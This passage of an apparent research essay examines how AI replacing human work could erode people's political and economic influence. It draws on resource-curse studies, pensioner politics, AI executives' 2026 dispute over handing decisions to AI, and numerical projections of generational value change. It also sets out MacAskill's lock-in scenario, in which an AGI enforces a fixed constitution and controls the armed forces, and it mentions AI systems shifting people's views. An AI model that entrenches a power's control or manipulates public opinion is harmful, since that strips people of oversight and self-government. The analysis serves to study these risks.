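2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because hardly anything gets done without human work and cooperation.
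3. If AI replaces that work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate efforts also become less effective.
4. Where companies or governments already gain by harming people, AI could help them do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies use their profits to lobby for weaker laws.
6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift away from what people want, people may lose control even of the resources they need to survive.

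People are both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP and payments to workers at about 60%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because firms pay them to work. If people no longer worked, they could not strike, and without some replacement for their wages, they could not influence what firms produce through what they buy.

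Ideas and customs have also depended on people to adopt them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that write, recommend content and talk with people could keep such an ideology in circulation even if few people believed it. They could also change people's views directly, so people might lose influence over culture and change their minds at the same time.

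States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their people. A government that treats the population too harshly also risks losing the loyalty of its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that risk.

People could lose influence without anyone planning it, because a company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that requires it may fall behind its rivals.

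Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and giving people the money would not solve the problem of lost influence, because citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it. The government would gain economic power over its citizens while losing its economic dependence on them.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar breakdown from an economist's point of view. Owners of capital have always needed workers. If they no longer do, they gain a reason to undo reforms such as public education and have no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho suggests that the power to strike might even pass from workers to AI companies, which could cut off a country's access to software it depends on, with an effect like a national strike. He presents all this as catastrophic but unlikely.

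These arguments make a good case that some of the reasons to look after people would weaken, but they can't show how much of people's present influence depends on those reasons. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this is hard to judge, since nobody has seen a society that didn't need human work. The closest real cases may be countries that depend on oil revenue.

### States that live on oil

Some countries rich in oil or minerals tend to end up with poor citizens and bad governments, which economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine call the AI version of this argument the "intelligence curse". A government funded by taxes on wages earns more if its people are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, but one funded by oil gets its money whether or not they are, so it gains less from schools and courts. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect on governments,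 and on companies that no longer need to attract staff. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and needs people to extract and guard it, whereas AI keeps improving and could replace the guards too.

Political scientists have studied the oil half of this comparison for decades. In a review of the research, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The usual explanation is that oil gives the ruler a large income that doesn't come from taxing citizens. The ruler uses it to keep taxes low and public spending high, which reduces the demand for democracy, and to fund the armed forces heavily so that they stay loyal.

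In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the statistical evidence that resource wealth tends to hold back democracy. Countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no such tendency.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so data from most of the two centuries could show little about oil's effects. Dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

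Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and the profits became state revenue. If the same holds for AI, the danger of governments neglecting their citizens would come when governments themselves got most of their revenue from AI. Large profits at AI companies would not be enough. By Drago and Laine's figures, governments are a long way from that level of dependence, since taxes on all companies supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022.

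Evidence also comes from countries whose oil is running out. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, the countries' scores on a democracy index from 0 to 1 followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 0.09 higher than that trend would predict, and about 0.13 higher in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, while pro-democracy protests became more common.

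This makes it less likely that oil countries are undemocratic only because of some fixed trait, such as their religion or location. But the results fit two explanations. Governments may have listened to citizens more because they needed their taxes, or they may have run short of money to buy off opponents. Both explanations give reason to worry about a government with growing AI revenue, which would not run short.

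The warning applies mainly to dictatorships. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions and types of institution. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti) describes the effect on existing democracies as ambiguous, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) says that researchers still disagree about whether there is a general curse, but that there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

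### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the standard counterexample. It puts its oil profits into a public investment fund, which Drago and Laine value at over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) also suggest that earlier institutions matter. Across 100 developing countries, they found signs of a political curse when they did not account for institutions that already promoted democracy.

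A rich democracy probably has more in common with Norway than with Saudi Arabia in 1975, although the countries where AI companies earn most of their money will not all resemble Norway. Democracy has also survived so far in Guyana, a poorer country that recently found vast amounts of oil. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics, though it has had only a few years to do so.

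However, Norway's government still depends on its people's work. Only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil, and most of the rest comes from an economy in which Norwegians work. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but not whether they would last if the government needed nobody's labour.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, states that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty,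 a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

Oman's rulers looked after people whose taxes they hardly needed, but gave them little say in government. People without work could likewise have good healthcare and a decent income but little political influence. Drago and Laine add that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones might have no revolt to fear, and so would lack the reason Oman's rulers had for sharing.

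### Votes without jobs

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. If everyone lost their jobs, nearly the whole electorate would want a share of what the machines produced, and a party that promised one should win easily.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but expect them to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones, until neither voters nor ministers could follow what the government was doing. Rights would also become easier to take away.

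Governments obey election results partly because they depend on people's work and the taxes people pay from their income. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would face strikes, unpaid taxes, and soldiers and officials who might not follow orders. The end of work would weaken all of these checks. But politicians also obey because their rivals would benefit from exposing them if they didn't, and because each party expects to need fair elections again. Those reasons could survive as long as no single person or party controlled the machines. Voters would therefore be safer in a country where many competing groups controlled the machines than in one where the president controlled them all, even if labour were equally worthless in both.

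Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them, because people make long-term plans around existing laws and owners have reason to protect the courts that protect their property. As a counterexample, Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's warrior class. Despite centuries of tradition, their status collapsed in the nineteenth century once the state had conscripts with modern rifles who could defeat them.

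Competition between countries could push in the same direction. A state that spends heavily on people who produce nothing may fall behind one that spends the money on more machines. Rich democracies already spend a great deal on pensions without collapsing, but so far their rivals have needed healthy, educated workers too. Persistence is a good reason to expect rights to survive the year work ends, but a weaker reason to expect them to last for a century.

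### Why governments listen to retired people

Retired people are the best evidence that people can have influence without working. Few politicians in rich democracies want to be known for cutting pensions. This could be because pensioners have legal rights, because there are so many of them, or because the state still needs their working relatives.

Legal rights alone don't seem to explain why pensions are often more secure than unemployment benefits, as they were in Germany. Unemployed people can also vote and claim benefits, and parliaments can change the law on either payment, so something else must make parliaments more careful with pensions.

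Retired people's numbers probably help them keep political influence without working. Suppose a quarter of adults are retired and 80% of them vote, compared with 60% of everyone else. Retired people then cast 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.45), or about 31%, of the votes. Their higher turnout comes partly from habit, and unemployment reduces young people's turnout in several countries, so future voters without jobs might not have the same advantage.

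Working relatives may matter just as much. If the government cut pensions, many workers would have to support their parents, and all of them would expect less in their own old age. Workers can strike as well as vote against the cut, and the government needs their taxes, so their leverage may also benefit pensioners.

These explanations are hard to separate because pensioners in democracies usually have all three of the rights, the numbers and the relatives. Citizens of small Gulf states such as Qatar are a partial test. Foreigners do most of the work there, so the state depends much less on its citizens' labour than most states do, yet citizens receive most of the public benefits. Legal membership can therefore be enough to secure an income. But Qatar's citizens have little say over their government, and the state still depends on foreigners' labour.

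If pensioners' influence comes from their rights and numbers, it should mostly carry over to a society without work, where nearly every adult would be in their position. But it would disappear if it depends on their working relatives, who would no longer have labour to withhold. Large numbers might also help less than they do now. Pensioners mostly agree on pensions and everyone else shares the cost, but a whole population living on public payments could split over how to divide the money between young and old, or between parents and childless people.

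### Income without wages

Even if workers have no leverage, customers might. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, models an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. Purchases act as votes on what to make, and the economy aims to maximise

value of consumption = Σ price × quantity

where the sum covers everything sold to people, at the prices they are willing to pay. McAllester uses a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that a central planner with this aim and a market of profit-seeking AI agents would satisfy the same conditions for the best outcome. People would not need to work for the economy to serve them.

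McAllester assumes this aim and doesn't explain why whoever controlled the machines would keep to it. The model also gives more votes to people with more money. He suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

People's share of spending can collapse even while they get richer. Suppose the public spends 80 of the 100 units an economy produces today. Automation then raises output to 2,000 units, and the public receives 5%, or 100 units. People can buy a quarter more than before, but they direct only 5% of production instead of 80%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. A boycott that would bankrupt most companies today would then barely affect them.

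Owning part of the machines would be more secure than a yearly payment from the government, because a minister couldn't cut it in the next budget. But owners still need courts to enforce their claims, and they can sell their shares or see other firms grow faster than their own. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite having been far richer at the start. A public fund like Norway's spreads the risk, but people can influence how it is used only through the government. Ownership and dividends could preserve a good deal of purchasing power, provided the public's share grew with the economy and voters or courts could defend it.

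### Measuring rights, their use and their effect

People can lose influence in different ways, and each needs its own measure.

| | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rights | What the law allows people to do | Voting rules, property law, limits on unions and protest |
| Use | How often people do it | Turnout records, membership lists, counts of protests |
| Effect | Whether it changes decisions | Comparing policies with what different groups wanted |

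Researchers can read formal rights from the law, though laws can be misleading where governments ignore them. Andersen and colleagues used an index from the Varieties of Democracy project that combines the right to vote with the fairness of elections and the freedom to speak and organise. In their sample it ranged from 0.013 for Saudi Arabia in the 1970s to 0.92 for Denmark in the early 1990s. Because the index mixes rights with practice, it is better for comparing countries than for finding out whether rights or practice changed.

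Records of what people do are the best measure of how much they use their means of influence. Surveys about what they would do are much worse, as the petitions in Battiston's experiment showed. People can also use these means less without losing any influence, for instance if they stay at home because they are content.

Effect is the hardest to measure. Researchers can collect a large number of proposed policies, find out how many people in each group supported them, and estimate

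chance that a policy passes = a + b × public support + c × owners' support

If b is 0.6, a proposal with 10 points more public support is 6 points more likely to pass, given the same support among owners. If b later falls to 0.1, the same difference in public support adds only 1 point. The sizes of b and c roughly indicate the weights to use in an influence-weighted mean.

The estimate depends on cases where the groups disagree. If owners and the public want the same thing, the public may get its way without having any influence. The equation also leaves out proposals that never reach a vote, and it can overstate the public's influence if the government or the owners first persuaded the public to agree with them. Tests that use a sudden change, such as a new group gaining the vote, are more convincing.

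Kulveit and colleagues suggest other signs to watch, including how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much these systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become. These would show where people had stopped taking part, but not whether they could still overrule a decision.

Labour's share of national income is a less reliable warning than it seems. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that it fell in the United States from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but they estimate that a falling share has helped raise American wages since the 1950s. The reason is that

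average wage = labour's share × output per worker

If automation raises output per worker from 100 to 130 while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, the average wage rises from 60 to 65. Workers could therefore have rising wages for years while their leverage shrinks. Wages can't keep rising until work ends, because when labour's share reaches zero the wage does too, however much the economy produces. Autor and Kausik also warn of political dangers if workers own little of the capital.

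### Giving up decisions by choice

People might also hand decisions to AI voluntarily, before or after they lose their work. In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should do so. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources and past remarks by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, which is that if AI makes fewer fatal mistakes, insisting on a human decision leads to more deaths.

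*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should answer to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task such as designing a drug. Axios stood by its story. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta also opposed one. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed.

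Dean Ball of OpenAI says many people in the industry expect AI to sideline humans because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (quoted in the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In his lecture, which he published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball urged his audience to reject this view.

This dispute is only weak evidence about what will happen, since all the executives involved say publicly that people should stay in control. But it shows that people close to the technology take the idea of handing over decisions seriously, and that some may favour it because they expect better results. The arguments about oil and taxes don't cover the possibility that people hand over decisions willingly, because they are based on the assumption that people lose influence when others stop needing them.

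Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable for any single task, but it is harder to maintain when the tasks include assessing benefit claims, drafting laws and advising ministers. Handing each task to AI could be sensible and leave everyone's formal rights intact, yet people would make fewer and fewer decisions. Companies and governments may also hand over decisions without asking the people affected.

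People can delegate a decision without losing influence if they are able to take it back. For that, they need to understand the decision as well as have the legal right to reclaim it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. One generation might hand over decisions that it still understood and could reclaim, but if the next generation wanted them back, it would have grown up without any practice in making them.

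## Projections for a society in which work ends for all ages

People can hand over decisions within a few years, but one set of adults takes about sixty years to replace another. A simple projection shows how much this difference in speed matters. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

Suppose adult life runs from 18 to 78, with equal numbers of people at every age. Half of today's adults, in every cohort, believe that everyone should contribute something to society. Only 30% of people who come of age from now on believe it, and nobody changes their mind. A sixtieth of adults die each year and as many young people replace them, so after t years the percentage who hold the belief is

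50 − 20 × t/60

Replacement alone lowers the average by 3.3 points in 10 years, 10 points in 30, and 20 points in 60, when the last of today's adults has died.

Suppose the end of work makes the belief 12 points more common among people aged 18 to 34, perhaps because they miss the careers they trained for, while older people's views stay the same. The young group covers 17 of the 60 years of adult life, so average support immediately rises by 17/60 × 12 = 3.4 points. If they keep their new view, the increase stays at 3.4 points for 43 years, until the oldest of them reach 78, and then shrinks to nothing by year 60.

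In the first decade the two processes almost cancel out. Average support is 50% before work ends and 50.1% ten years later, so a pollster who compared only those two averages would miss the changes within cohorts. After ten years, support is 62% among people aged 28 to 44, 50% among older people and 30% among the newest adults.

### When people lose influence as well

So far, people's opinions have determined every outcome. Leave out the shock, and suppose that people's share of influence over decisions falls from 100% to 60% in ten years. The other 40% passes to another source, such as AI systems or the people who own them, which gives the belief a weight of only 10%. The influence-weighted mean in year 10 is then

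0.6 × 46.7 + 0.4 × 10 = 32

Keskintürk's formula divides the 18-point fall into three parts if we treat people and the new source as two groups and replace population shares with influence.

| Part of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lost influence | (0.6 − 1) × 50 + 0.4 × 10 | −16.0 |
| Replacement | 1 × (46.7 − 50) | −3.3 |
| Interaction | (0.6 − 1) × (46.7 − 50) | +1.3 |
| Total | | −18.0 |

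The interaction is positive because by the time people change their minds, their opinions count for less. A poll in year 10 would still find 46.7% support. Generational replacement would take 48 years to lower the average by 16 points, while lost influence would do so in ten.

That comparison depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If the source gave the belief a weight of 40%, lost influence would account for only 4 points. At 90%, lost influence would raise the outcome by 16 points, and the belief would count for more in decisions than it does among people. Nobody has measured how much influence people would lose or how fast, either.

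Suppose instead that the source copies current public opinion. The outcome in year 10 is then 46.7%, the same as public support, although people directly determine only 60% of it. If support then suddenly rose by 10 points and the source kept copying, the outcome would also rise by 10 points, but 4 of those points would depend on the copying. If the source had stopped updating in year 10, the outcome would rise by only 6 points.

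A copy that nobody updates also becomes less accurate as generations change. By year 60, 30% of people would hold the belief, but the source would still use the 46.7% recorded fifty years earlier, and the outcome would be 36.7%.

### How fast generations can replace one another

Generational turnover can change average support for a belief only slowly. If adult life lasts sixty years and the population is constant, one-sixtieth of adults are replaced each year. Even if everyone who died held the belief and no new adults did, support would fall by only about 1.7 percentage points a year. This limit does not apply to changes of mind or losses of influence.

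If adult life lasted 120 years and half as many people came of age each year, the population would stay constant and generations would replace each other half as fast. The table compares this with societies in which deaths stop. In every case, 50% of today's adults and 30% of newcomers hold the belief.

| | Newcomers after 10 years | Support after 10 years | Support after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
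| 60-year adult lives, constant population | 16.7% | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| 120-year adult lives, half as many entering | 8.3% | 48.3% | 40.0% |
| No deaths, entry continues as before | 14.3% | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| No deaths, half as many entering | 7.7% | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| No deaths, nobody entering | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The second row describes a society where people have lived long lives for generations. A society that suddenly extended adult life to 120 years would start with nobody over 78, so nobody would die of old age for the first sixty years. The fourth row would apply during those years.

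If old people today have the same views as other adults, stopping deaths makes little difference in the first decade as long as young people keep arriving, because newcomers still make up 14% of adults. The difference is larger if support for a belief rises evenly with age, from 30% among the youngest adults to 70% among the oldest, and newcomers also support it at 30%. Ordinary replacement would then lower average support by 6.1 points in ten years, because the people who died would be the belief's strongest supporters. Without deaths, support would fall by 2.9 points.

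The entry of new generations is already slowing in some countries. Deaths now outnumber births in five of the G7 countries, according to Ipsos' *Generations Report 2026* (2026). Fewer births mean fewer new adults 18 years later, unless immigration makes up the difference, so generational change could slow even if lifespans did not increase.

### Would very long lives freeze values?

In *The Problem of Generations*, Mannheim (1928) traces the idea that lifespan sets the pace of social change to the French philosopher Auguste Comte. Comte thought longer lives would slow progress, because the old would hold it back for longer, and shorter lives would speed it up. He saw dangers in both. If change came too fast, people would move on from one way of life before exhausting its possibilities.

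Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and nobody replaced it. In our own society, young people come to the culture without a lifetime of experience shaping how they see it. Mannheim called this "fresh contact" and thought it let each generation choose again what to keep. An immortal generation would have to learn to forget instead. Its basic attitudes would probably persist, which would be an advantage if they were good but would leave the society one-sided.

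In *The ethics of human life extension* (2015), the bioethicist Chris Gyngell uses this to argue against radical life extension. He argues that much longer lives could make human cultures less able to evolve, which might leave people more vulnerable to extinction, harm institutions that support well-being, and impede moral progress. *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*, an article he co-wrote for The Conversation, adds that societies would have to have fewer children to avoid overpopulation, which would slow turnover further. People with moral views more than a century old could still be in power, and even with healthy brains they would tend to look for evidence that they had been right.

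*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes a similar view from the sociologist Steve Fuller, that breaks with past thinking have often required new generations who lacked their elders' experience.

In the computer model of scientific communities in *Social Effects in Science* (2009), simulated scientists influence one another and become increasingly certain of their opinions, until the community changes its mind only as stubborn older members retire or die. With a low death rate, most opinions remain extreme. But newcomers bring change only if they arrive with different opinions, and in the model they tend to favour the majority's theory. In several runs, social pressure also made the minority who were right give up their view.

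Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, reject the argument that longer lives would lead to stagnation. They think flexibility depends much more on health, education and openness than on lifespan, and that anti-ageing treatment would preserve the mental sharpness people need for new ideas. Elections and term limits could remove entrenched leaders without relying on their deaths. They point out that Germany and the Nordic countries have remained innovative as their populations have aged. They also expect treatments to improve gradually, which would give institutions time to adjust. De Magalhães has a stake in the outcome because he is chief scientific officer of a company in the field and advises a longevity investment fund.

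The reply about mental sharpness addresses only part of the problem. Mannheim deliberately left physical and mental ageing out of the thought experiment. In his account, people become set in their ways because they fit each new experience into a framework they already have. A rejuvenated brain would presumably keep that framework. However, someone with a century left to live would have more reason to reconsider a mistaken view than someone with five years left.

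The German and Nordic evidence is also weak on this point, because it concerns technology rather than values and because people in those countries still die at about 80. Term limits apply to officeholders, but not to voters or the machines' owners.

If overpopulation forced a society to limit its numbers, Han and de Magalhães would rather it prevented births than withheld treatment from the living. This may well be more humane, but it makes their answer to stagnation harder to defend, because it moves society towards the last row of the table, where no new people arrive and replacement changes nothing.

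*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* replies that institutions have repeatedly adapted to longer lives. The average marriage 150 years ago lasted no more than a few decades, whereas in 2020, 7.7% of married American couples had passed their fiftieth anniversary. People now marry later and divorce more often. This shows that customs can change as lives lengthen, but these changes happened while new generations were still replacing old ones.

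Better evidence comes from adults who did change their views. Americans over 60 became more tolerant between 1972 and 2004, and many East Germans moved towards western views after reunification and had not moved back by 2017. Mannheim thought that adults could make fresh contact with their culture when they emigrated, moved from the countryside to a town, or rose into another class, although this would be less radical than a newborn's contact with it. The end of work would put every adult in something like the emigrant's position, so values could change a good deal at first even if nobody died. It is much less certain whether they would change again a century later.

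Han and de Magalhães reply on moral grounds that societies exist for the people in them, so it makes no sense to treat death as a tool for social progress. One can accept this and still expect long lives to slow changes in values, which would then be a problem to manage by other means.

### Persistent path-dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks values could stop changing for far longer than a lifetime. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he uses the title term for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good that future is likely to be.

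MacAskill prefers this term to the more familiar "lock-in", which suggests a society that cannot leave its current state. A society's rulers might be able to change it but never want to, or it could keep changing within a narrow range fixed by some early event. The best definition of lock-in he knows, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, instead concerns uncertainty about future values. Before lock-in, powerful people or AI systems might end up with many different values, and afterwards only a few of those possibilities remain likely.

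The obvious objection is that history has never settled down. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it drops into a slot. Past rulers could not fix the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could help remove all three limits:

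- A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted.
- Rulers could live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
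- People could choose the preferences of the beings they create. Citizens designed to approve of their government would not need watching.
- People could alter their own minds so that a religious or political belief became impossible to give up.

Other developments would remove sources of disruption. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. A world government would have no rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, existing powers could hold what they had indefinitely.

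Lock-in can happen gradually. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 years to gain another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in could therefore become irreversible well before anyone has the technology to fix values permanently.

In the projection, support still falls to 40% after sixty years without deaths if young people keep arriving. Long life could nearly freeze outcomes, however, if those newcomers had little influence. If they were half of all adults by then but had only 10% of the influence, the influence-weighted mean would be 48%. Designing the next generation would preserve opinion more effectively. If its makers gave 50% of newcomers the belief, replacement would never change the average, however fast people came and went. An AGI that enforced a fixed constitution would work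 like the source that stopped updating, except that its share of influence could grow to 100%.

One of MacAskill's examples of rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs illustrates his point about death. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. There is plenty of historical evidence that rulers would try to fix their values if they could, but much less that anyone could keep control for thousands of years, because the tools MacAskill describes do not yet exist.

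He is not confident that they will. He estimates that the range of likely values for the future, as measured by variance, will narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He wrote that a power that ruled Earth would still meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. That offers little reassurance on a human timescale. He also objected to MacAskill's proposal for a central power strong enough to halt change for a while, which was meant to stop one culture from crowding out the rest. Such a power could presumably be misused to halt change for much longer.

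### Growing up without expecting to work

The projection assumes that, from the first year onwards, 30% of new adults hold the belief. But everyone who comes of age in the first 18 years after work ends will have been born before it ended, and many will have spent years at school preparing for a job. If these people resembled today's adults and only people born later differed, average support would stay at 50% for 18 years. After 60 years it would have fallen by 14 points instead of 20.

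Mannheim's theory gives some reason to expect people born after the end of work to differ from those born before it. He thought that people interpret later experience through their first impressions, even when they spend their lives rejecting those impressions. He also distinguished memories people acquire themselves from memories they take over from others, and thought that only the first kind really stuck. Children born after work ended would hear about it from their parents, much as children today hear about a war their parents lived through.

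He also thought a tradition lasts only as long as the group that holds it stays in roughly the same social position. On that view, the belief that adults should support themselves would fade once nobody could. The East German evidence suggests his claim is too strong, at least for one generation, since young people with eastern parents still differed from others on some questions 27 years after reunification.

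It is harder to say what would form these people's values in place of work. They would still have families, schools and friends, and they would learn something about their standing from who paid their income and on what conditions. Mannheim warned against assuming that the young are naturally progressive, since many German students of his time were less so than older liberals. He thought their politics depended mainly on whether society gave them room to pursue their own aims. A cohort that could win elections, run clubs, do science or start families on equal terms might be content with the existing order, but a cohort that found every position of influence occupied by people who had become rich before work ended would have good reason to want a different one, though Marienthal suggests it might give up instead.

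Long lives would make the second case more likely. With ordinary lifespans, everyone who was an adult when work ended would be dead sixty years later. If people stopped dying but young people kept reaching adulthood, those earlier adults would still be half of all adults by then, and they might own most of the wealth.

People who were young when work ended would remember the change, but those born later would have known nothing else. *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* notes that wars and depressions seem to mark the people who come of age during them. There is no obvious reason why the continued absence of work should do the same. Mannheim thought that people reflect mainly on the parts of life that change has made problematic, so later cohorts may never think that life without a job needs explaining.

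Members of the same cohort might also react differently to an event. In *Generational Imprinting*, Keskintürk (2026) studied white Americans' attitudes to the police before and after the killing of George Floyd and the protests of 2020. He argues that major political events divide the members of a cohort as much as they divide cohorts from each other. The 12-point shock in the projection could hide such a division, because it is only the net effect of some young people adopting the belief and others abandoning it.

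### What each process would look like in the data

To tell generational turnover, changed minds and lost influence apart, researchers would need surveys that began before work ended, repeated interviews with the same people, and records of what governments and companies decided.

| Process | Surveys of new samples | Repeated interviews | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort replacement | Each cohort stays level while the national average drifts | Few lasting changes | Follow opinion |
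| Lasting changes of mind | Cohort averages move, sometimes suddenly | People keep their new answers | Follow opinion |
| Shock to the young | Young cohorts jump, and the difference ages with them | Lasting changes mostly among people who were under 35 | Follow opinion |
| Lost influence | No change needed | No change needed | Respond less when opinion changes |
| A source that copies opinion | No change needed | No change needed | Match opinion for as long as the copying continues |

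The surveys should show most clearly whether generational replacement is changing opinion. Replacement alone can't move a national average by 5 points in a single year, so if that happens, something else must have contributed.

If a cohort's average opinion shifts, researchers can interview its members repeatedly to learn whether they changed their minds and kept their new views. They would also have to look at the shift in the average, because Kiley and Vaisey's test can miss a change that affects everyone equally.

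Researchers would have to wait to distinguish a shock to the young from an age effect. Twenty years later, a cohort difference would appear among people aged 38 to 54, who were 18 to 34 at the time of the shock, while an age effect would appear among the new group of 18- to 34-year-olds.

If people lost influence, the only sign would be that decisions responded less to public opinion. In the projection, a 10-point rise in support moves the outcome by 10 points at the start and by 6 points after ten years if the source keeps its own view.

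If a source copies people's opinions, decisions would respond fully to those opinions for as long as the copying continued. To find out how much this depends on the source's cooperation, researchers would need a case in which the copying stopped, or a trial in which people made the same decisions without the source. Decisions would also match opinion if the source had persuaded people to agree with it. The order of events would help distinguish the two, because a copying source changes its choices after opinion changes, while a persuasive source keeps its position as opinion moves towards it, most of all among the people who have the most contact with it.
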